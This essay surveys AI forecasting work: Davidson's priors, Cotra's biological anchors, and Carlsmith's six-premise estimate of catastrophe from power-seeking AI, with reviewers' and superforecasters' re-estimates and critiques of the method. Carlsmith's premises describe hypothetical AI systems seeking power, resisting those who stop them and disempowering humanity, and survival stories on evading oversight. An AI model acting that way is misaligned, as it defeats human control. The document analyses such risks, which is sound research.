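Laplace's prior, in the top row, implies that the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Davidson rejected this prior because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

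The table shows that decades of failed attempts to build AGI are weak evidence that it is far off, though people sometimes treat them as proof. For someone who started at 1/1000, 64 failures barely change the estimate. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% is relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

### The chance on the first trial

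Davidson used four reference classes to choose this probability. He considers the most relevant to be ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so they give little evidence of how often such efforts fail. He got 1/50, 1/300 or a lower bound of 1/3000, depending on how heavily he discounted for this. These values imply a 12%, 4.2% or 0.5% chance of AGI by 2036, so estimates from this one class differ by up to a factor of 24.

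Davidson counted perhaps two past developments that transformed work and society as AGI might, which suggests a figure of at most 1/130, or 7.7% by 2036. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, which would give 6.4%, though he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. For the remaining reference class, he counted about ten transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, we should expect the world to be transformed every few years, so he capped the figure at 1/100, or more strictly at 1/300.

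Davidson settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, without using a formula. He says he chose these classes because he could get a number out of them, and that reasonable people's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a plain-language guide to the report, calls the choice of classes one of the most important parts of the framework.

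Davidson also admits, as few forecasters do, that he sometimes judged the inputs by whether the resulting probability of AGI looked reasonable. This resembles the broker who kept looking until a table gave a plausible accident rate. Checking the output is a sound way to reject Laplace's prior, which gives an absurd answer for 1956, but it also means his results partly reflect what he expected to find.

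### When the trials began and what counts as one

Davidson preferred to start in 1956 but tried other dates. One was about 2000, because by then researchers could afford roughly as much computing power as a brain has. Another was about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. One could even argue for 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then.

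| Chance on the first trial | Start in 2000 | 1956 | 1650 | 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 43% | 19.8% | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

The last column counts a year of Bronze Age farming the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials. The estimate for 1/300 was then about 3%, not far below the original 4.2%.

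Changing what counts as a trial matters more. A trial could be a 1% increase in all the AI research ever done, or in the computation used for the largest training run. These are Davidson's results for a 1956 start and a first-year chance of 1/300.

| Trial | Assumption | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | None | 4.2% |
| 1% more research | Research grows 3% a year | 3.2% |
| 1% more research | Research grows 11% a year | 7.9% |
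| 1% more research | Research grows 21% a year | 11% |
| 1% more computation | Largest run costs $100 million by 2036 | 7.0% |
| 1% more computation | Largest run costs $100 billion by 2036 | 13% |

The 7.9% is easy to reproduce. Davidson assumed that 1/300 suits a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half years of ordinary progress. The 64 failures therefore count as 159 and the next 16 years as 40, which makes the chance 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

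To use computation as his unit, Davidson needed an exchange rate between computation and research, which he took from an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, while total research roughly doubled, better methods cut the computation needed for a fixed result by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. He therefore treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. With a one-to-one rate, the 13% in the last row would be 22%, and with a one-to-ten rate it would be 8.1%. The two models are not independent, because Davidson also averaged in some of Cotra's biological estimates, which helped raise his central figure for this unit to 15%.

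For his overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the weight to each unit and 10% to AGI being impossible. He gave 85% probability to a 1956 start and 15% to a 2000 start. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate fell to 1% with more sceptical weights and a first-year chance of 1/1000, and rose to 18% with more aggressive weights and a first-year chance of 1/100. He set all these weights by intuition and published a tool in which readers could enter their own.

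Since then, AI systems have advanced enough to often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress doesn't affect the calendar-year model, which records only whether AGI exists. With six more failures by the end of 2026 and ten years left, the 4.2% falls to 10/379, or 2.6%. Davidson anticipated this problem, calculating that his central estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. He presented the model as a starting point for people to update on other evidence.

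The starting point still matters after such an update. Suppose someone judges recent progress to be ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Davidson's 8% then becomes 47%, his low estimate of 1% becomes 9%, and his high estimate of 18% becomes 69%.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the only existing example of general intelligence, the human brain. If we knew how much computation it took to "train" a brain, we might guess how much it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

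One could count the operations in a single brain as it grows up, or in every nervous system since the first neurons evolved. To estimate the second, Cotra assumed about 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. She gave more weight to a less literal approach, which imagines a neural network about as powerful as a brain and asks how much training it would need:

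training computation = *F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>α</sup>.

*F* is the computation the network does to process one second's worth of human experience. Cotra put it at about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. *P*, about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. *KP*<sup>α</sup> is the number of pieces of feedback needed to train that many parameters, with *K* and α taken from experiments on existing networks. *H*, the horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse.

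Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A system that answers customers' calls can learn from exchanges lasting seconds or minutes. But transformative work might need abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations, in which case each piece of feedback could take years. Her horizons run from one second to 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years. Because the model multiplies everything else by *H*, its estimate also varies by nine orders of magnitude across that range. Cotra split the range into three anchors.

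| Anchor | Basis | FLOP | Weight | Rough median date if it had all the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | Around 2030 |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% or 20% | Early 2040s |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | Mid-2040s |
| Medium horizon | Feedback in 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | Around 2052 |
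| Long horizon | Feedback in 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% or 20% | Early 2060s |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 2080 or later |

The figures for computation and weight come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The summary lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long horizon, while other accounts of Cotra's report reverse these weights. Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

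To turn computation requirements into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better methods would halve the amount needed every two or three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. After that, falling prices and better methods would together cut the cost of training an equally capable model tenfold about every four years. The table's dates use these rates to convert each anchor's distance from the medium-horizon anchor into years. They are approximate, and the later ones are probably too early, because she expected progress in price and methods to level off eventually.

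So the choice of a single anchor could move the median by about fifty years. With Cotra's weights, the chance of transformative AI reached 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050, and in 2022 she revised it to 2040.

Each anchor involved further choices. When Davidson borrowed the lifetime anchor, he used 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the total for a brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. Cotra's estimate is ten thousand times higher. She raised it partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a low figure implied that AI systems already built by 2020 had a good chance of being transformative, which they were not.

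### Do the anchors bear on the question?

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had coined "reference class tennis", attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with people who had used the brain to predict AGI, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much a program needs from how much a brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He also expected a new approach to make the calculation obsolete, and thought that, if anything, Cotra's dates were too late.

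Earlier attempts have a mixed record. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec first predicted AGI for 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000, and both predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which is still a reasonable forecast in 2026. But Moravec's first date was wrong and his second was thirty years later, so the occasional good forecast doesn't show that the method works.

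Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make. Cotra had not claimed that AI would develop as brains did, or that her calculation settled when AI would arrive. Karnofsky had also argued, in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the method is useful for setting limits. If training one enormous model by brute force would work, transformative AI should arrive by about the time developers can afford to do it, and a cleverer method could only bring that date forward.

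This answers the complaint about watts fairly well, because electricity never held AI back, while in 2020 there were good reasons to think that computation did. But a limit is a weaker claim than a median. A limit of 2050 is compatible with AGI in 2030, whereas Cotra's published distribution gave AGI by 2030 a probability of less than 10%.

### Checking the inputs

Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* By then, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible. Nobody could yet score the Bio Anchors forecast because transformative AI had not arrived, but the forecast's inputs had been public for more than five years, and people could compare them with what had happened.

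Cotra's model implied that effective computation, the amount used in training multiplied by improvements in method, would grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, so she foresaw much of the boom in data centres. Most of the error came from her assumption that better methods would make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they made it about three times as efficient. Correcting that assumption alone would have raised her predicted growth to about 8.3-fold a year.

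Cotra had relied mainly on the same image recognition study that Davidson used, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers had been working directly on the study's benchmark, and progress on something so broad seemed likely to be harder. She noted that other readers might adjust the figure in the opposite direction, and that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. So a poor choice of reference class did seriously damage the forecast, but that class was a set of image classifiers, and most of the argument had been about brains and nematodes.

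The choice of anchor affected the forecast less than the argument about anchors suggested. Alexander reports that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, so the result barely changes if you keep only the most plausible one, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days. The growth rate of effective computation matters a great deal. At 10.7-fold a year, effective computation would have passed the lifetime anchor's 10<sup>28</sup> by about the end of 2024, evidently without producing transformative AI, and would pass the medium-horizon anchor in about 2031. In 2025, John Crox did a more careful version of this calculation by putting Epoch AI's data into a later model of Davidson's, which extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. The forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

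Some critics had found the weak point earlier. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's conclusion rested largely on the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, and added in passing that its forecast of how methods would improve came from one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, guessed correctly that methods would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also objected that using single values for such quantities, instead of ranges, made the model too confident. Both critics could do this because Cotra had published her inputs as well as the year 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* also used those inputs, comparing them with the forecasts of people in a tournament.

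The shift to earlier forecasts supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that Cotra's dates were too late, though no new approach has yet replaced the one she modelled. His own view is much harder to check. The closest he came to giving a date was a not entirely serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would end the world by 2030. Whether he wins or loses, we will learn very little about which of his beliefs were right.

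Correcting the image recognition study's estimate brings Cotra's date forward by decades, but Davidson's published workings show that it makes early AGI less likely in the version of his model that counts computation. If methods make training three times as efficient every year, seven years of research are equivalent to about eleven doublings of computation instead of five and a half. His model then gives more weight to research and less to each doubling of computation. Assuming a $100 billion training run, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 13% to about 8%.

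## Joseph Carlsmith's six premises and the people who re-estimated them

Davidson and Cotra estimated when AGI might arrive, but not how dangerous it would be. Their colleague Joseph Carlsmith took up that question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split one path to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Twelve reviewers then assessed the same argument, and their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of almost four million.

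### The argument

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best people at something that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system with goals its makers didn't intend has a reason to seek power and resist anyone who tries to stop it.

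| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
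| High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for timelines was his own forecast, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research but which he did not defend in the report. He gave the incentives premise 80% rather than more because collections of specialised tools might do most jobs without planning. He found alignment difficulty much harder to judge. For the next two premises, he expected smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from humanity losing control for good. He had not thought much about the last premise.

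Carlsmith also had two doubts about the argument as a whole. It described "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He had also discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts when choosing his six numbers, so his estimate already includes an outside view, but nobody can tell how much this lowered it.

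Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Using low values for every premise gave a total of about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, but he does not seem to have published new values for the premises. Doubling the probability of either premise he had put at 40% would be enough to reach the new total, as would multiplying each of the first five probabilities by 1.15. These changes would reflect very different views about what had become more dangerous.

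### The re-estimates

Open Philanthropy asked for the reviews, and Carlsmith published them with a summary of each reviewer's numbers. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with top records in short-range forecasting tournaments. They worked alone, then discussed their answers as a team. The table gives their medians from May 2023. The last column is the overall probability each reviewer or group stated, which may not equal the product of the other columns.

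| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | 95% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
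| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
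| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, used only three premises. He estimated a 95% chance of something like alignment difficulty, assuming only that people can build APS systems, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if they deploy misaligned ones.

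Reviewers with opposite opinions about the premises can arrive at similar totals. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but would almost certainly cause a high-impact failure if the earlier premises held. The anonymous reviewer thought the systems were very likely but such a failure was unlikely.

Most of the gap between Thorstad and the others comes from his answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. With Carlsmith's 40% for both, Thorstad's total would be 0.7% instead of 0.00002%. Changing one premise at a time in Carlsmith's estimate shows the same thing. The table below does this with the reviewers' lowest and highest answers, leaving out Soares and the second anonymous reviewer because their answers are incomplete or conditional on different things.

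| Premise changed | Lowest answer | Total | Highest answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10% | 0.8% | 90% | 7.1% |
| Incentives | 20% | 1.3% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% | 0.013% | 80% | 10% |
| High-impact failures | 10% | 0.8% | 95% | 7.5% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 0.06% | 95% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 50% | 2.7% | 98% | 5.3% |

Changing any one premise could not raise Carlsmith's total above 13%, because even certainty that alignment is difficult would only multiply it by two and a half. But a low enough probability for any one premise can make the total arbitrarily small, so someone arguing for a high risk has to defend high probabilities for all six.

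### One judge, two totals

Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Part of the difference may be catastrophes that don't fit the six premises. Eli Lifland, for example, gave 30% for Carlsmith's argument and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. Kokotajlo also suspected that multiplying a list of stages gives estimates that are too low. If so, he could reasonably trust his direct estimate more, but a reader must still choose between his two numbers.

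The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, while the median of their overall estimates was 1%. This gap can arise even if every forecaster was consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first answers 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and these multiply to 4%, but the three people's products are 9%, 9% and 4%, so their median is 9%. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% chance, although over a much longer period.

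Multiplied together, the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises came to twice Carlsmith's, while those for the last three came to about a fiftieth of his. They thought people would probably build dangerous systems and then almost certainly stop them. They also gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regarded this last question as more a matter of ethics than forecasting, and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their six probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%.

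Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly in response to the superforecasters' lower numbers. He did not find their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how much weight their short-range forecasting records deserve on questions about 2070. The experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had been similarly hard to persuade. But Carlsmith recognised that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, their lower numbers should make him less worried. People who choose a reference class could apply the same test.

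Carlsmith had also checked his own consistency by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He wrote other versions that estimated the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which came to about 95%. He did not consider this much protection against bias, because he had deliberately made the numbers agree and was already used to thinking in six premises.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

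In 2016, Yudkowsky gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to the error that Kokotajlo and Soares suspected. His main example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of 1/64, or about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had done the first four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of completing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

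Yudkowsky thought several mistakes combined to make such estimates too low. People often forget that the probability of each stage should assume all the earlier ones have happened, and even those who remember don't adjust enough. For example, someone who doubted Trump in August can suppose that he wins the early states, but will probably still picture a weak candidate. Actually seeing him win would change their view of him and of the voters much more.

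A list of stages may also leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome. And people dislike giving very high probabilities because they sound overconfident. Six stages with an 89% chance each have about a 50% chance of all happening. If a cautious forecaster says 75% for each, the overall probability falls to 18%. Splitting the same event into twelve stages at 75% each lowers it to 3%, so a sceptic who wants a low answer can keep adding stages.

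Caution about extreme probabilities can also make an estimate too high. If Thorstad is right to give the alignment difficulty premise a probability of 0.1%, a reviewer who says 10% because 0.1% sounds overconfident will overestimate the total risk a hundredfold. So the direction of the bias depends on whether the true probabilities of the stages are mostly near one or include some near zero, which is what the reviewers disagreed about.

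Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could later be revived. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages, as a footnote to the original had explained. He had looked for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. He agreed that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row. He also agreed that an early version of his estimate had included so many categories of "other" failures that they added up to 75%, which he had corrected in a later version.

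Kaufman also denied being a motivated sceptic. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. This was a small, private form of preregistration, and few estimates of AI risk have anything similar.

He defended the method more generally by pointing to businesses, which estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the shares who get through each step. These estimates work fairly well, but they can draw on counts of thousands of visitors at every step, and there are no past cases of AI systems disempowering humanity to count. More relevant evidence came from a commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and who said the best forecasters there broke questions into stages all the time. Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding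 or failing, which is reasonable, since his own estimate and Silver's article are too few to show a general bias.

Carlsmith discussed the charge in his report. He pointed out that an argument with few premises can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. He also accepted that his total was a lower bound, since AI might cause a catastrophe even if not all six premises are true.

### Correlated answers and many routes

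Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give high probabilities to others. In one analysis, 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises were positive. Perhaps general beliefs, such as that society handles strong incentives badly, influence several answers at once. A sceptic who doubts every premise and then sees the first three come true should therefore give more weight to what the people who expected them think about the fourth. This adjustment is difficult to make for a sequence of events that has not happened.

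The evidence from the reviews is weak, however. The analysis left out the second anonymous reviewer and spread Soares's two answers of 95% over the last five premises, which gave him a very high value for each. Without him, only 10 of the 15 correlations are positive, which could easily be chance with so few reviewers. Correlation across reviewers also doesn't make it wrong to multiply one reviewer's answers, provided that reviewer conditioned each answer on the earlier ones.

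Soares had a more basic objection to the structure, because he thought survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. Lifland similarly thought that Carlsmith's premises lead people to imagine a particular AI system and ask whether it will take over, when safety requires that nobody deploy a system that would. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. Carlsmith agreed that this kind of safety mattered, but thought that asking about good futures in general would bring in too many other problems, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

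Arguments that list many routes to disaster can overstate the risk, which is the opposite error to the multiple-stage fallacy. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. If the true chance for each is 2%, the total is only 18%. Both 2% and 10% sound modest, so a small overestimate for each route can produce a large overestimate of the total. Routes may also overlap, in which case adding their probabilities counts some futures twice. People seldom write out this calculation. They more often say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, which suggests a high total but is harder to check than Carlsmith's six numbers.

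### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with four ways humanity might survive. Science might prove too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI (technical plateau), or humanity might ban it (cultural plateau). If people do build it, its goals might keep it from destroying us (alignment), or we might reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of doing so (oversight). The philosophers treat these stories as layers of protection, all of which must fail for humanity to be destroyed.

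They argue that this puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk, because those people have to say which story they believe. As Vredenburgh (2025) puts it in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a decision-maker starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then considers what might save it. This helps to find gaps in an optimist's reasoning, but the probability of destruction is still a product of conditional probabilities, one for the failure of each layer.

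With a 50% chance of failure at each layer, the result is 6.25%. But Cappelen and colleagues also state the danger as two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Giving 50% to each of these results in 25%, while giving 50% to each of Carlsmith's six premises results in 1.6%. A person with no opinion about AI could arrive at any of the three totals, depending on how many parts the question was divided into. The two studies' totals also aren't directly comparable because Carlsmith's estimate ends in 2070 and the survival stories cover a few thousand years.

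Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much the result can change even when the estimator claims to know nothing. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other, aligned AI, which would be unavailable if alignment had failed. Grossi supposes that half of all oversight methods depend on alignment, which lowers oversight's chance of success from 50% to 25% and raises the total to 9.4% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75). If a third of the methods depend on alignment and another third on a ban, the total is 10.4%.

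These corrections are needed only if the original 50% ignored the earlier failures. Cappelen and colleagues had said that each probability should assume those failures, so someone who followed their instructions has already made the correction. Grossi has given a clear example of Yudkowsky's first mistake, which is easy to make when every answer is 50%.

His other, more damaging criticism is that the four stories may not be the only ones. One could add a fifth layer for everything nobody has thought of, and giving it a 50% chance of failure would halve the total to 3.1%. But if that layer contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failure, the total falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for choosing a number, or even a range, for this layer, and therefore none for the total.

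He also argues that the layers can weaken each other. For example, a ban might stop most research without stopping AI from improving itself, leaving people to face a powerful system with outdated methods of control. The probability of oversight would then be lower than if humanity had never tried a ban. The conditional probabilities could include this effect, but few people answering four short questions are likely to think of it.

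In their reply to critics, the three philosophers accept a related point from Leonard Dung, that their method gives only an upper bound on the risk if it leaves out survival stories. For example, they had not clearly included a story in which many powerful AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest. They doubt that the omissions matter much. Someone who estimates whether a friend will come to a party by listing illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter will usually have covered the likely reasons for staying away. But people know those reasons from experience of many parties, and nobody has watched a civilisation survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

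Carlsmith's total is a lower bound because he left out ways for things to go wrong. The other study left out ways for things to go right, which makes its total an upper bound. This suggests using both totals, but each is a bound only if the probabilities used to calculate it are correct, and the two studies would need to share a time frame and a definition of catastrophe.

### Spreading the uncertainty

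All these calculations use one number for each part. Froolow (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, used a range of numbers instead, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk from out-of-control AGI is below 3%. Froolow, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions mostly followed Carlsmith's structure, but Froolow dropped the timelines premise by assuming that someone invents AGI, and added a premise to exclude cases where people deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task.

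Multiplying the average answers to the six premises gave 18.7%. When Froolow asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%. For the experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The direct estimate was higher in both groups, as Yudkowsky would expect, but by much less than a factor of two.

Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations. A computer randomly picks one respondent's answer to the first premise, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplies the six answers. Froolow repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were above 50%.

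The results cluster at the low end for the same reason that changing one premise could lower Carlsmith's total far more than raise it. The total is the product of the six answers, so one very low answer makes it low however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise that.

It doesn't follow that the risk is below 3% for someone making a decision. Suppose a garage has mixed up two identical-looking cars, one with a 0.1% chance of crashing on the way home and the other with faulty brakes and a 50% chance. A driver who takes one without knowing which has about a 25% chance of crashing, even though one of the cars is very safe. The corresponding average of Froolow's 5,000 results is 9.6%. Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which would give 3% for the two cars. Froolow mainly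 wanted readers to look at the whole distribution, and argued that funders should try to find out whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world. This is good advice, but it applies equally if the average risk is 9.6%.

Picking each answer from a different person causes a more serious problem. Imagine a pessimist who gives 90% to all six premises and an optimist who gives 10% to all six. Multiplying each person's answers gives 53% for the pessimist and 0.0001% for the optimist. If the computer mixes their answers, 57 of the 64 possible combinations come out below 1%, although one of them thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. Most combinations describe a view neither person holds, such as that alignment will be very hard but AI will almost certainly cause no serious damage.

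Froolow found some correlation between answers but considered it too small to change the conclusion. A reader suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers together instead of mixing answers from different respondents. This change alone raised the average from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%.

The method also uses Carlsmith's structure. A model with several independent routes to catastrophe would give higher results, since one high answer would be enough to make the total high. Froolow acknowledged that the choice of structure needed separate study, and tested a version that merged some of the premises, leaving four. This made very low risks somewhat less common but hardly changed the geometric mean.

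Even within this structure, the claim that a risk below 3% is more likely than not depends on whose answers are used. Froolow reran the simulation with only the self-described experts, then with answers adapted from Carlsmith and his reviewers. In both cases, only about 35–40% of results were below 3%.

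## Surveys and tournaments in which the wording moves the answer

Most published figures for AI risk come from asking a group of people for a probability and reporting the median answer, rather than from a list of premises like Carlsmith's. The main choices are therefore whom to ask and how to word the question.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts in private and then debated in teams online. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

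According to the organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few people changed their minds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described some of the debates in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, *#200*, 2024). An expert might cite the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

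The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but shrank by only about a third as a ratio, from twelve to eight. Karger put little weight on the change, partly because news during those months could also explain it.

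The final medians for earlier dates show the same problem of measurement.

| AI causes extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
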